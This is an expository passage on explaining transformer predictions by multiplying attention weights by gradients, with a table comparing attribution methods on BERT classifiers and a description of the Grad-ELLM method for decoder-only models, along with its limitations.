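A model with one attention layer shows why multiplying each weight by its gradient helps. The gradient with respect to a word's weight is the word's contribution $s_t$, so the product is $\hat\alpha_t s_t$, the exact amount the word adds to the raw output. In the review "Loved it, truly", the weights were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and the contributions 4, 0 and 2, so the products are 0.4, 0 and 1.6. "Loved" and "it" have the same attention weight, but the product shows that "it" adds nothing. With many layers, the product is only an approximation, because the output generally doesn't change in a straight line as the weight shrinks to zero.

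Eggen and colleagues compared such scores on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. The table shows how much the output fell after they masked the highest-scoring tokens; higher values are better. SHAP estimates Shapley values by masking many combinations of words.

| Method | SST | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention of the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
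| Grad-SAM, all tokens' attention | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention times gradient, classification token only | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Plain attention scored well above random. Multiplying it by gradients raised the score by more than 60 percent on every dataset, to a level close to or above SHAP's, and took only one forward and one backward pass. But gradients helped only with the right choice of attention weights. Grad-SAM, which includes every token's attention, did no better than the classification token's plain attention on AG News and did worse on IMDB.

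*Faithfulness Evaluation* also introduces a combined method for decoder-only models, Grad-ELLM. For each token $i$, it multiplies the attention weight $\lambda_i$ by the vector $v_i$ that attention averages, and by the gradient $w$ of the next token's raw output with respect to the result:

$$H_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the entries $c$ of the vector. Unlike rollout, this accounts for what each token contributes as well as how much weight it gets. For $\lambda_i$, Grad-ELLM replaces the model's softmax attention weights with raw attention scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which spreads importance over more words. In the removal test, using the softmax weights instead raised Llama's average from 0.269 to 0.284 and left Mistral's unchanged.

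Grad-ELLM's lead at finding words whose removal changes the output may come partly from tuning. For each model and dataset, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* chose the number of layers to combine that scored best on the same kind of test, while the other methods had no such tuning.

Good results for scores that combine attention with gradients don't show that attention weights alone are a good explanation, since the gradient supplies information that the weights lack. The correlation test is also much less informative for combined scores, because a score that includes the gradient can correlate with gradient importance for that reason alone.
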